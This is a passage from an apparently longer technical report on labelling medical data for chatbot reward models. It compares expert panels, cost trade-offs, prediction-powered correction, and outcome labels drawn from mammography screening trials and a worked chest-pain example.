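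A dermatologist in the same article described a worse reason for a panel to agree. During training, an organiser told the doctors not to suggest rare diagnoses. She was diagnosing skin conditions from a single photograph and would normally have listed rare diseases as well as common ones. She suspected the instruction was meant to avoid time-consuming disputes. An instruction like this raises kappa but removes knowledge that the developer presumably hired specialists to provide.

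In Krause and colleagues' procedure, the specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three missed a lesion, their mistake became the reference grade. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy or follow-up.

Adding members who make different mistakes may make a panel more accurate. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that groups combining doctors and language models diagnosed written cases most accurately. The risk for reward labels is that a language model on the panel may share the mistakes of the model being trained.

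### Agreement between panels

If panels removed most of the error, separate panels would reach the same conclusions. *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion*, a review, describes the largest test of agreement between panels for diseases that scar or inflame the lungs. Seven teams from seven countries diagnosed the same 70 patients. Every team included at least one lung physician, one radiologist and one pathologist, who discussed each patient before choosing a diagnosis.

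The teams' agreement on first-choice diagnoses had a kappa of 0.50. Their agreement on how likely each disease was varied widely, from a weighted kappa of 0.71 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the best-defined of these diseases, to 0.29 for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic reaction to something the patient inhales. A model trained on one team's labels would learn to diagnose hypersensitivity pneumonitis the way that team does.

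The teams were more confident than their members. They made 77% of their diagnoses of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis with high confidence, compared with about 65% for physicians and radiologists working alone. Weighting labels by confidence would therefore give panel labels more influence, even for diseases on which panels often disagree with each other.

In Elmore and colleagues' simulation, second opinions made labels more consistent. Two single pathologists agreed on 70.4% of the slides, while two separate groups using second opinions agreed on 79.3%, and kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.71. About one slide in five would still get a different label from a different group.

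Adjudicators of chatbot answers also disagree. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts decided whether sections of chatbot answers contained errors, after ordinary annotators had judged them. Most sections went to one adjudicator, but some went to two, who agreed so poorly that the paper advises against treating an adjudicator's decision as the truth. In contrast, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, report a weighted kappa of 0.88 among physicians who checked answers against a detailed rubric written for each question. As with VERA-MH, the rubric had probably settled many points on which the physicians might have disagreed.

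### Many cases or many labels per case

The table compares the measured gains with their cost. The last column gives the main kind of error that each method leaves in place.

| Method | Judgements per case | One expert | Combined | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pathologists, and a third if they differ | 2.3 | 24.7% wrong | 18.1% wrong | Atypia |
| Five doctors' lists pooled | 5 | 62.5% right | 80.3% right | Diseases few doctors consider |
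| Nine doctors' lists pooled | 9 | 62.5% right | 85.6% right | Diseases few doctors consider |
| Vote of three retina specialists | 3 | 74% to 82% of damage found | 88% found | Small lesions |
| Discussion by the same specialists | 3, plus discussion | 74% to 82% of damage found | Sets the standard | Lesions all three miss |

For training data, the alternative is to spend the same money on new cases. Suppose a developer can afford B labels and collects k labels per case, which pays for B/k cases. For answers of one kind, the variance of the error in the average score is

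$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}{B/k} = \frac{k\,\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{B}$$

where σ_c² is the variance due to real differences between cases and σ_ε² is the variance due to disagreement between physicians. The result is always smallest when k is 1. With the HealthBench figures (0.067 and 0.11), it is 0.177/B for one label per case and 0.311/B for three. A developer who wants three labels per case would need 76% more labels for the same precision.

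The same is true of comparisons. If labels are flipped at random at an error rate e, a label's usefulness is proportional to (1 − 2e)². If a vote of three cuts the error rate from 18% to 9%, the voted label costs three times as much as a single label but is less than twice as useful. If experts are evenly split on a comparison, the vote is no more useful than a single label.

Single labels win this comparison only under certain conditions. They have to come from many experts, because one expert's habits don't average out. The reward model also has to learn from similar cases instead of memorising individual labels, which is less likely for rare diseases with few similar cases. And new cases have to be cheap. If preparing a case costs C and a label costs L, the best number of labels per case is

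$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C}{L} \times \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_c^2}}$$

With the HealthBench figures, the best number of labels per case is one if preparing a case costs the same as a label, about three if it costs four times as much, and four if it costs ten times as much.

Lyu and colleagues report that their physicians worked for 632 hours at $24 an hour, a total of $15,173, or $2.16 and 5.4 minutes for each of the 7,034 comparisons. It is unclear whether this total includes the three votes on each comparison or only the work on the criteria, which needed an average of 1.34 rounds of revision, each involving two physicians. If it includes both, physicians spent less than a minute on each task, which seems too fast for careful medical judgement.

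If one vote takes two minutes, it costs $0.80, and the same budget would buy about 19,000 votes, enough to label 19,000 comparisons once or 6,300 three times. But Lyu and colleagues found only 7,034 medical comparisons among the 103,575 public ones they searched. Once each of those had a label, they could spend more money only on repeat labels or on creating new comparisons. They also had a good reason to vote before writing criteria, because physicians would spend more time on each comparison's criteria than on the vote, and criteria written to fit the wrong answer would waste that time.

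Doctors have a reason to agree quickly when they aren't paid for the time they spend reconciling their diagnoses. Under this arrangement, a Chinese dermatologist often worked two or three hours for one hour's pay.

Test data need more labels per case, because errors in them limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues accordingly had all ten physicians mark 200 questions and only two physicians mark each of another 3,600.

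### Extra opinions only for disputed cases

For yes-or-no labels, asking a third physician only when the first two disagree gives the same result as taking a majority vote of three physicians on every case. If the first two disagree on 30% of cases, this requires almost a quarter fewer labels.

Philipp and colleagues used a version of this design for their 3,600 questions. If the first two physicians disagreed on any of a question's five answers, another physician marked all five. Two physicians disagreed on about 16% of the answers. If these disputes had been scattered at random, 58% of the questions would have had at least one, and the extra physician would have spent much of the time marking answers that weren't in dispute. The true share of questions is probably lower, because disputes tend to cluster on hard questions.

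Across all 3,600 questions, the same physician cast the deciding vote whenever the first two disagreed, so this physician's habits may have influenced a large share of the disputed labels. A developer could avoid this at no extra cost by rotating the role among the ten physicians.

Another way to save money is to check only the labels most likely to be wrong. In HealthBench these are the "not met" labels, and a second physician would dispute about half of them. Checking only these would require second opinions on 23% of cases and find half of all disagreements. But it would change wrong "not met" labels to "met" without correcting any wrong "met" labels, so the reward model would learn to be too lenient.

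Elmore and colleagues found that obtaining second opinions only when the first pathologist diagnosed atypia or worse reduced overdiagnosis of benign slides from 12.9% to 6.0%. This approach could not correct slides that the first pathologist wrongly reported as benign, because those slides did not receive a second opinion.

A developer could also try to predict which cases experts will dispute. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes models trained to identify the patients whose doctors are most likely to disagree. Disagreement may be harder to predict for chatbot answers, since Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict disputes in HealthBench from the text.

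### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Developers can also combine a small set of carefully checked labels with a large set of ordinary ones. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades. They used 3,737 images, whose grades had been settled by discussion, only to choose the model's design and settings. Their final model graded about as well as individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the discussed grades, because they also enlarged the training set and changed the network.

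*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains a more direct method, prediction-powered inference. Suppose single physicians have labelled 10,000 chatbot answers and called 85% of them safe. A panel then labels a random 500 of these answers and calls 80% safe, whereas the single physicians had called 86% of the same 500 safe. The single physicians' figure was 6 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 6 points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 79% for all 10,000 answers.

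The training version applies the same correction to the loss:

$$L = L_{trusted} + \lambda\,(L_{cheap,\,all} - L_{cheap,\,trusted\ cases})$$

The first term is the loss on the panel's labels. The terms in brackets are the losses on the cheap labels, first for a large set of cases and then for the cases that the panel also labelled. The bracket is zero on average, so the cheap labels reduce random variation without biasing the model away from the panel's standard. The constant λ sets how much weight the developer gives them.

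The panel has to label a random sample of cases. If it labels only disputed cases, as in most adjudication, the cheap labels will look much worse than they are, and the correction will be too large. A developer who also wants to adjudicate disputed cases needs a separate random sample for the correction.

The number of panel labels also limits the precision. Unless the cheap labels predict the panel's labels perfectly, more of them cannot reduce the error below a level set by the size of the trusted sample. Frankel and colleagues therefore accept some of the cheap labels' bias in exchange for less random error. In the simplest case, the best share of the bias to correct is

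$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where B is now the bias of the cheap labels, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the part of their variance that the cheap labels cannot predict. With 500 trusted labels and an S of 0.1, a bias of 6 points calls for 95% of the full correction, but a bias of 1 point calls for only 33%.

In experiments on general and mathematical tasks, this method did better than earlier ones when human labels were scarce. It was designed for cheap labels from language models, but it should also work with single physicians' labels. It can only bring those labels closer to the panel's, including any habits the panel's members share.

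### Keeping the votes

Votes and panels both discard the disagreement between experts. Schaekermann and colleagues cite the criticism that majority voting ignores dissenters' insights and produces artificial consensus. *Beyond Majority Vote* likewise treats medical adjudicators' judgements as one more view of the data, alongside those of ordinary annotators and fact checkers.

Once the developer has paid for every vote, keeping them all costs nothing more. If two of three physicians prefer answer A, the developer can enter all three choices in the training data, and the best-fitting reward for A is then higher than the other answer's by log(2), or 0.69. Keeping only the majority label would make the split vote look unanimous.

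A developer who keeps the individual votes, rather than only the majority label, can also treat different kinds of disagreement differently. Suppose one of five physicians calls an answer dangerous. The majority label is "safe", and the average safety score is 0.8. For advice about chest pain, a developer might reject any answer that even one physician considers dangerous, because that physician may have noticed something the others missed. The average may be good enough for disagreements about tone.

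Even when physicians disagree, a chatbot has to tell a patient with a tight chest something, and a reward has to make one answer more likely than another. Training also tends to exaggerate a narrow preference. If 60% of physicians prefer answer A to answer B, A's lead in reward is 0.41, the natural log of 60/40. Training normally includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies A's starting odds over B by e^(lead/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model will choose A about 98% of the time. It would reproduce the physicians' 60% only if β were 1.

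Keeping the votes lets the developer decide how to turn them into a reward after labelling is finished. The developer can choose a rule, test it and change it without paying the physicians again. Keeping the votes does not by itself make a model reflect the range of medical opinion. In some cases the developer can also reward an answer that tells the patient that doctors differ and explains what the choice depends on.

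## Labels taken from what happened to the patient

Later events sometimes reveal that a whole panel of doctors made a mistake. If three radiologists agree that a mammogram looks normal and a biopsy finds breast cancer six months later, a developer can still label the mammogram "cancer". A label based on a later event like this is called an outcome label.

### From a mammogram to an outcome label

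Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, built outcome labels for 115,973 British women to test Google's system for reading mammograms. The British programme invites women for a mammogram every three years, and two readers check each one. If the readers suspect cancer, the woman returns for more tests and perhaps a biopsy. If they don't, she goes home, and the researchers have to wait to find out whether she had cancer.

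The follow-up period was 39 months, which gave women time to attend the next screening even if it ran late. A mammogram got the label "cancer" if the woman's records showed a cancer found at that screening, at the next one, or in between. For most women, the label "normal" required a clear mammogram at the next screening.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share that the AI had flagged on the first mammogram |
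|---|---|---|
| At the first screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| Total | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The same system therefore detected 91% or 54% of cancers, depending on how long the researchers waited. A developer who stopped after the first screening would have labelled as healthy 1,125 women who were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The readers' joint decision would also have appeared to miss no cancers, because only the cancers they found would have counted.

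Waiting longer creates the opposite error, labeling an image "cancer" when it shows none. Some of the 789 cancers found at the next screening were probably too small to see three years earlier, or hadn't started. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, uses a shorter wait, counting a mammogram as normal after 24 months without cancer. No waiting period removes the problem, because a later diagnosis doesn't show what was visible in the original image.

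Researchers have to ask radiologists again to find out what was visible. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two experienced radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. The two together classified each mammogram as truly negative, showing minimal signs or containing a cancer that the first readers had missed. This consensus read had the added difficulty that both radiologists knew every woman had developed cancer.

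An outcome label can also reward a lucky guess. Google's system recalled 6.5% of all women, and recalling women at random at that rate would have flagged about 6.5% of the interval cancers. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the system marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in 58.1%. A reward based only on whether cancer was found later would have given full credit for marks in the wrong breast.

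### How much judgement an outcome still contains

Death is the outcome that needs the least judgement to label, since doctors may disagree about the cause but not about whether the patient died. Laboratory results need somewhat more. A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, gives a number that does not depend on the doctor's opinion, but people still decide whether to order the test and what level counts as abnormal.

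A biopsy result depends partly on judgement, because a pathologist chooses the label after looking at the tissue. Pathologists in the US breast study agreed closely on invasive cancer but often disagreed on atypia. "Invasive cancer on biopsy" is therefore a fairly dependable outcome label, but "atypia on biopsy" is effectively a single-expert label.

Of the labels taken from what happened to the patient, the final diagnosis in the notes depends most on judgement, although the doctor who writes it has more evidence than was available on the first day. Some final diagnoses rest on a decisive test and others on one doctor's impression, but the reward for matching them is the same in both cases.

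### Lung diagnoses at a later visit

Doctors agree more when they have more evidence. Han, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Follow-up Evaluation in the Diagnostic Algorithm*, gave four lung physicians the records of 56 patients whose lungs were inflamed or scarred for no known reason. The physicians diagnosed each patient from the first hospital visit, then from a later visit, on average seven months afterwards. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.349 to 0.620 overall and from 0.125 to 0.614 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.

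Each physician's agreement with the final diagnosis also increased, from weighted kappas of 0.40–0.61 to 0.73–0.90. This doesn't show that the physicians became more accurate, because the same four physicians settled the final diagnosis in discussion with a radiologist and a pathologist. If the whole group had misjudged a patient, the physicians could have agreed with the final diagnosis and still been wrong.

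Treatment also complicates the result, because 51 of the 56 patients had received steroids by the later visit, so the physicians were seeing the effects of the drug as well as the disease. Han and colleagues also suggest that physicians may have avoided diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis because that diagnosis would have denied the patient steroids. Most of the increase in agreement on this disease came from eight patients. One physician had tentatively diagnosed them with it while his colleagues disagreed, and the diagnosis later changed to match his colleagues' view.

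The group changed its diagnosis for only six of the 56 patients, while individual physicians changed 54 of their 224 diagnoses. Either the group was mostly right the first time, or it held on to its first opinion. To tell which, researchers would need evidence that did not come from the group, such as how long patients with each diagnosis lived. The later diagnosis is probably a better label than the earlier one, but it is still a panel's opinion.

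### Knee pain and the limits of a shared scale

Patients can supply facts that no panel of doctors has. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested another possibility, that the radiologists' grades leave something out.

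They trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported, using only the knee X-ray. They then measured how much the racial gap shrank when they compared patients with the same severity score. The gap was 10.6 points on a standard knee scale. Radiologists' grades explained 9% of it (about 1 point), and the network's predictions explained 43% (about 4.6 points).

The network's only input was the knee X-ray, so the result suggests that some of the unexplained pain has a visible cause that the usual grades don't capture. Adding more radiologists and taking a vote would not have revealed it, because they would all have used the same grading scale. A reward model trained on their grades would have underrated the damage in these patients' knees.

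Patients' reports also involve judgement, since two people with the same damage may give different scores. But each patient scores only their own knees, so the dataset resembles one labelled by a large pool of experts.

### When the model is better than the doctor

Outcome labels matter more as models outperform the doctors who would otherwise label their answers. In October 2026, *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains that one language model plays five doctors in the system. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the work.

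EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 simulated difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The system asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Physicians reached the expected diagnosis in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

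One patient in the study had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone investigated nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach-bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. If a physician had labelled this case "nerve disease", a reward for matching that label would have penalised the correct answer.

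The published scores give a lower limit on how often a model rewarded for agreeing with a physician would lose its reward for a right answer. If the model is right on 83% of cases and the physician on 36% of the same cases, then on at least 47% of them the model is right and the physician is wrong. The two can agree on at most 53% of cases, because both can be right on at most 36% and share a mistake on at most 17%. Training the model to agree with the physician more often than that would make it less accurate. For the emergency cases, the lower limit is 33%.

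These figures overstate the problem for most datasets. The physicians were generalists working alone, and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that specialists who could consult each other might have done better. Medical journals also choose hard cases that end in a clear diagnosis. A specialist labelling routine cases in her own field would be right far more often than 36% of the time.

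The gap between models and individual physicians also appears with other systems and on real cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises an earlier *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency cases. Newer models have since replaced o1.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the researchers used those evaluations as the right answers, they would count any correct diagnosis that the physicians missed as an error. They can avoid this by also recording what later tests and visits reveal.

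### One example of what can go wrong

Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice about chest tightness, like the man in the first example, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. These 100 include 80 of the 200 people with typical symptoms and 20 of the 800 with vague symptoms. Doctors send 90% of the people with typical symptoms and 15% of those with vague symptoms to hospital, choosing at random within each group. The hospital's tests detect every heart attack. Heart attacks kill 24% of patients without treatment and 4% with it, and nobody dies of anything else.

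| Group | People | Heart attacks | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms, sent to hospital | 180 | 72 | 2.9 | 1.6% |
| Typical symptoms, not sent | 20 | 8 | 1.9 | 9.6% |
| Vague symptoms, sent to hospital | 120 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Vague symptoms, not sent | 680 | 17 | 4.1 | 0.6% |
| Everyone sent to hospital | 300 | 75 | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| Everyone not sent | 700 | 25 | 6.0 | 0.9% |

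The hospital tests 300 of the 1,000 people and finds 75 heart attacks. If the developer labels everyone else healthy, including the 700 people without a test result, only 25 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, a much lower error rate than for one physician's label. But those errors include 17 of the 20 heart attacks among people with vague symptoms. A model trained on these labels would estimate their risk at 0.4% instead of 2.5%. The outcome labels reflect the doctors' belief that vague symptoms are harmless, because the doctors chose whom to test.

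Leaving out the untested patients gives the right risk in this example, because three heart attacks among 120 people is 2.5%. This works only because the doctors in the example chose whom to test at random within each group, whereas real doctors test the patients who worry them.

Danish screening data contain the same distortion. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compares an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 screenings. The researchers set the system to detect the same share of cancers as the radiologists, so the totals are almost identical (1,292 and 1,291). But the system flagged 1,166 of the cancers found at screening and 126 interval cancers, while the radiologists flagged 1,252 and 39. A developer who counted only cancers found at screening would conclude that the system detects 79% of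 cancers and the radiologists 85%. The radiologists look better on that count because their suspicions helped decide who had a biopsy.

Some patients disappear from the records. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no follow-up with similar women who did, and they acknowledge that this may have removed women who couldn't attend for social or economic reasons. Local databases were also missing some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases until each service's rate matched its rate in national records.

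**Treatment.** In the table, hospital is much safer for both kinds of patient. Yet 1.0% of the people sent there die, compared with 0.9% of those not sent, because doctors send the people who are most likely to be having a heart attack. If the developer rewards advice when the patient survives, the reward will therefore slightly favour staying at home.

The developer can correct this by comparing people with similar symptoms. At the death rates of those sent to hospital, 4 of the 1,000 people would die (200 × 1.6% + 800 × 0.1%). At the death rates of those not sent, 24 would die (200 × 9.6% + 800 × 0.6%). This correction needs a record of whatever influenced the doctors' decisions. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that o1 worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. If a doctor sends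 a man to hospital because he looks grey and is sweating, and the notes omit this, the developer cannot correct for it. The correction also depends on the 20 people with typical symptoms whom doctors didn't send, of whom only about two died. If doctors had sent everyone with typical symptoms, the developer would have had no one to compare them with.

A patient's outcome depends partly on luck. Of the 25 people whose heart attacks the doctors miss, 19 survive, so a reward based on survival is positive for the bad advice in 76% of those cases. Three people die after receiving the right advice, which the reward then penalises. These errors average out only over many patients. For people with vague symptoms, going to hospital lowers the death rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. Detecting that difference by the usual standards for a clinical trial would take about 2,200 patients for each kind of advice, whereas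 a physician can judge the advice in a few minutes.

A reward based only on survival also ignores the downsides of sending people to hospital. It would teach a model to send everyone, because that gives the fewest deaths. Sending all 800 people with vague symptoms, rather than none, would save four lives and give 780 people an unnecessary trip. Somebody still has to decide whether that is worthwhile, because the answer isn't in the death records.

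Labels based on patient outcomes can take years to arrive. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system alongside routine screening in London in 2023 and 2024, they couldn't wait 39 months for outcomes to show whether its settings were right. After two weeks, they found that it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, so they raised the threshold. They had chosen the original settings using data from about eight years earlier, and equipment, patients and readers' behaviour had changed since then.

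Some old outcome labels remain useful even though language models change faster than mammography machines. Researchers can use a confirmed diagnosis to score any future model's answer to the same case. But they can't use a record that a patient survived after following certain advice to score a new model that recommends something different, because nobody knows what would have happened if the patient had followed the new recommendation.

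### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Randomly assigning patients solves several of these problems because it makes the groups alike before treatment starts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, the system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The researchers compared the two methods mainly by interval cancers, which are a fairer test than cancers confirmed after a recall because they usually come to light through symptoms, regardless of how the mammogram was read. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

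| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Only 175 of the trial's 106,000 women had interval cancers. These cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, but it did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

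The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI-supported screening had found just 11 more, its share would have been 273 of 355, or 76.9%. More than half of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the other 65 cancers, which had no counterpart in the standard group during the two years of follow-up.

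Doctors would probably have found some of these extra cancers at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. Overdiagnosis is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AI group's advantage held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which doctors more often suspect of being harmless. Later screenings could provide a better test, because if the extra cancers were early finds, doctors should later find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

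Researchers can make this comparison for groups but not for one woman. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that early cancer therefore has no true label based on outcomes. Some tumours never cause harm, but a pathologist identifies cancer by how the cells look, not by whether the tumour would have caused harm. Doctors then treat nearly every cancer they find, so they rarely see what a tumour would have done untreated. If a treated woman is well ten years later, the treatment may have saved her or may have been unnecessary.

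Adamson and Welch suggest training models on three categories, with a separate one for tissue on which pathologists disagree. This would keep a model from learning to give overconfident answers on borderline cases, but it would not identify harmless cancers, since pathologists can all agree that a tumour is cancer even if it would never have spread.

A reward for every biopsy-confirmed cancer gives the same credit for a harmless tumour as for a deadly one. A model could increase its reward by getting very good at finding tiny, slow-growing cancers, because biopsies would confirm them as cancer. A reward based on deaths from breast cancer would avoid this, but it would require far more women and many more years than the Swedish trial.

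### Answers that no outcome can check

Much of what physicians judge in a chatbot's answer never appears in a medical record. No test result shows whether the chatbot should have told a suicidal user that it was an AI, or whether its reply to a frightened parent was kind. Developers could ask users to rate the answers, but those ratings are also opinions, and users may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

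Developers can use outcomes to check some advice given under uncertainty, provided the chatbot states a probability. For example, it might tell people with vague chest symptoms that their risk of a heart attack is 2.5%. A common method is to penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a heart attack and 0 otherwise. If 2.5% of these people have a heart attack, the average penalty is 0.0244 for saying 2.5%, 0.0250 for saying 0% and 0.0300 for saying 10%. Saying 2.5% scores best, but only by 0.0006 over telling everyone they are safe, so a developer would need a great many outcomes to train the chatbot to say it.

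The method can't be used on an answer that says only that the pain "could be serious". It also can't settle how high the risk should be before a chatbot recommends an ambulance, or whether a psychiatrist should hold a patient against his will. Records can show what happened to patients who were held and to similar patients who weren't, but not how much weight the patients' wishes deserved. For these questions, a developer has only people's judgements, and the closest available substitute for an outcome is a panel whose individual votes are recorded.
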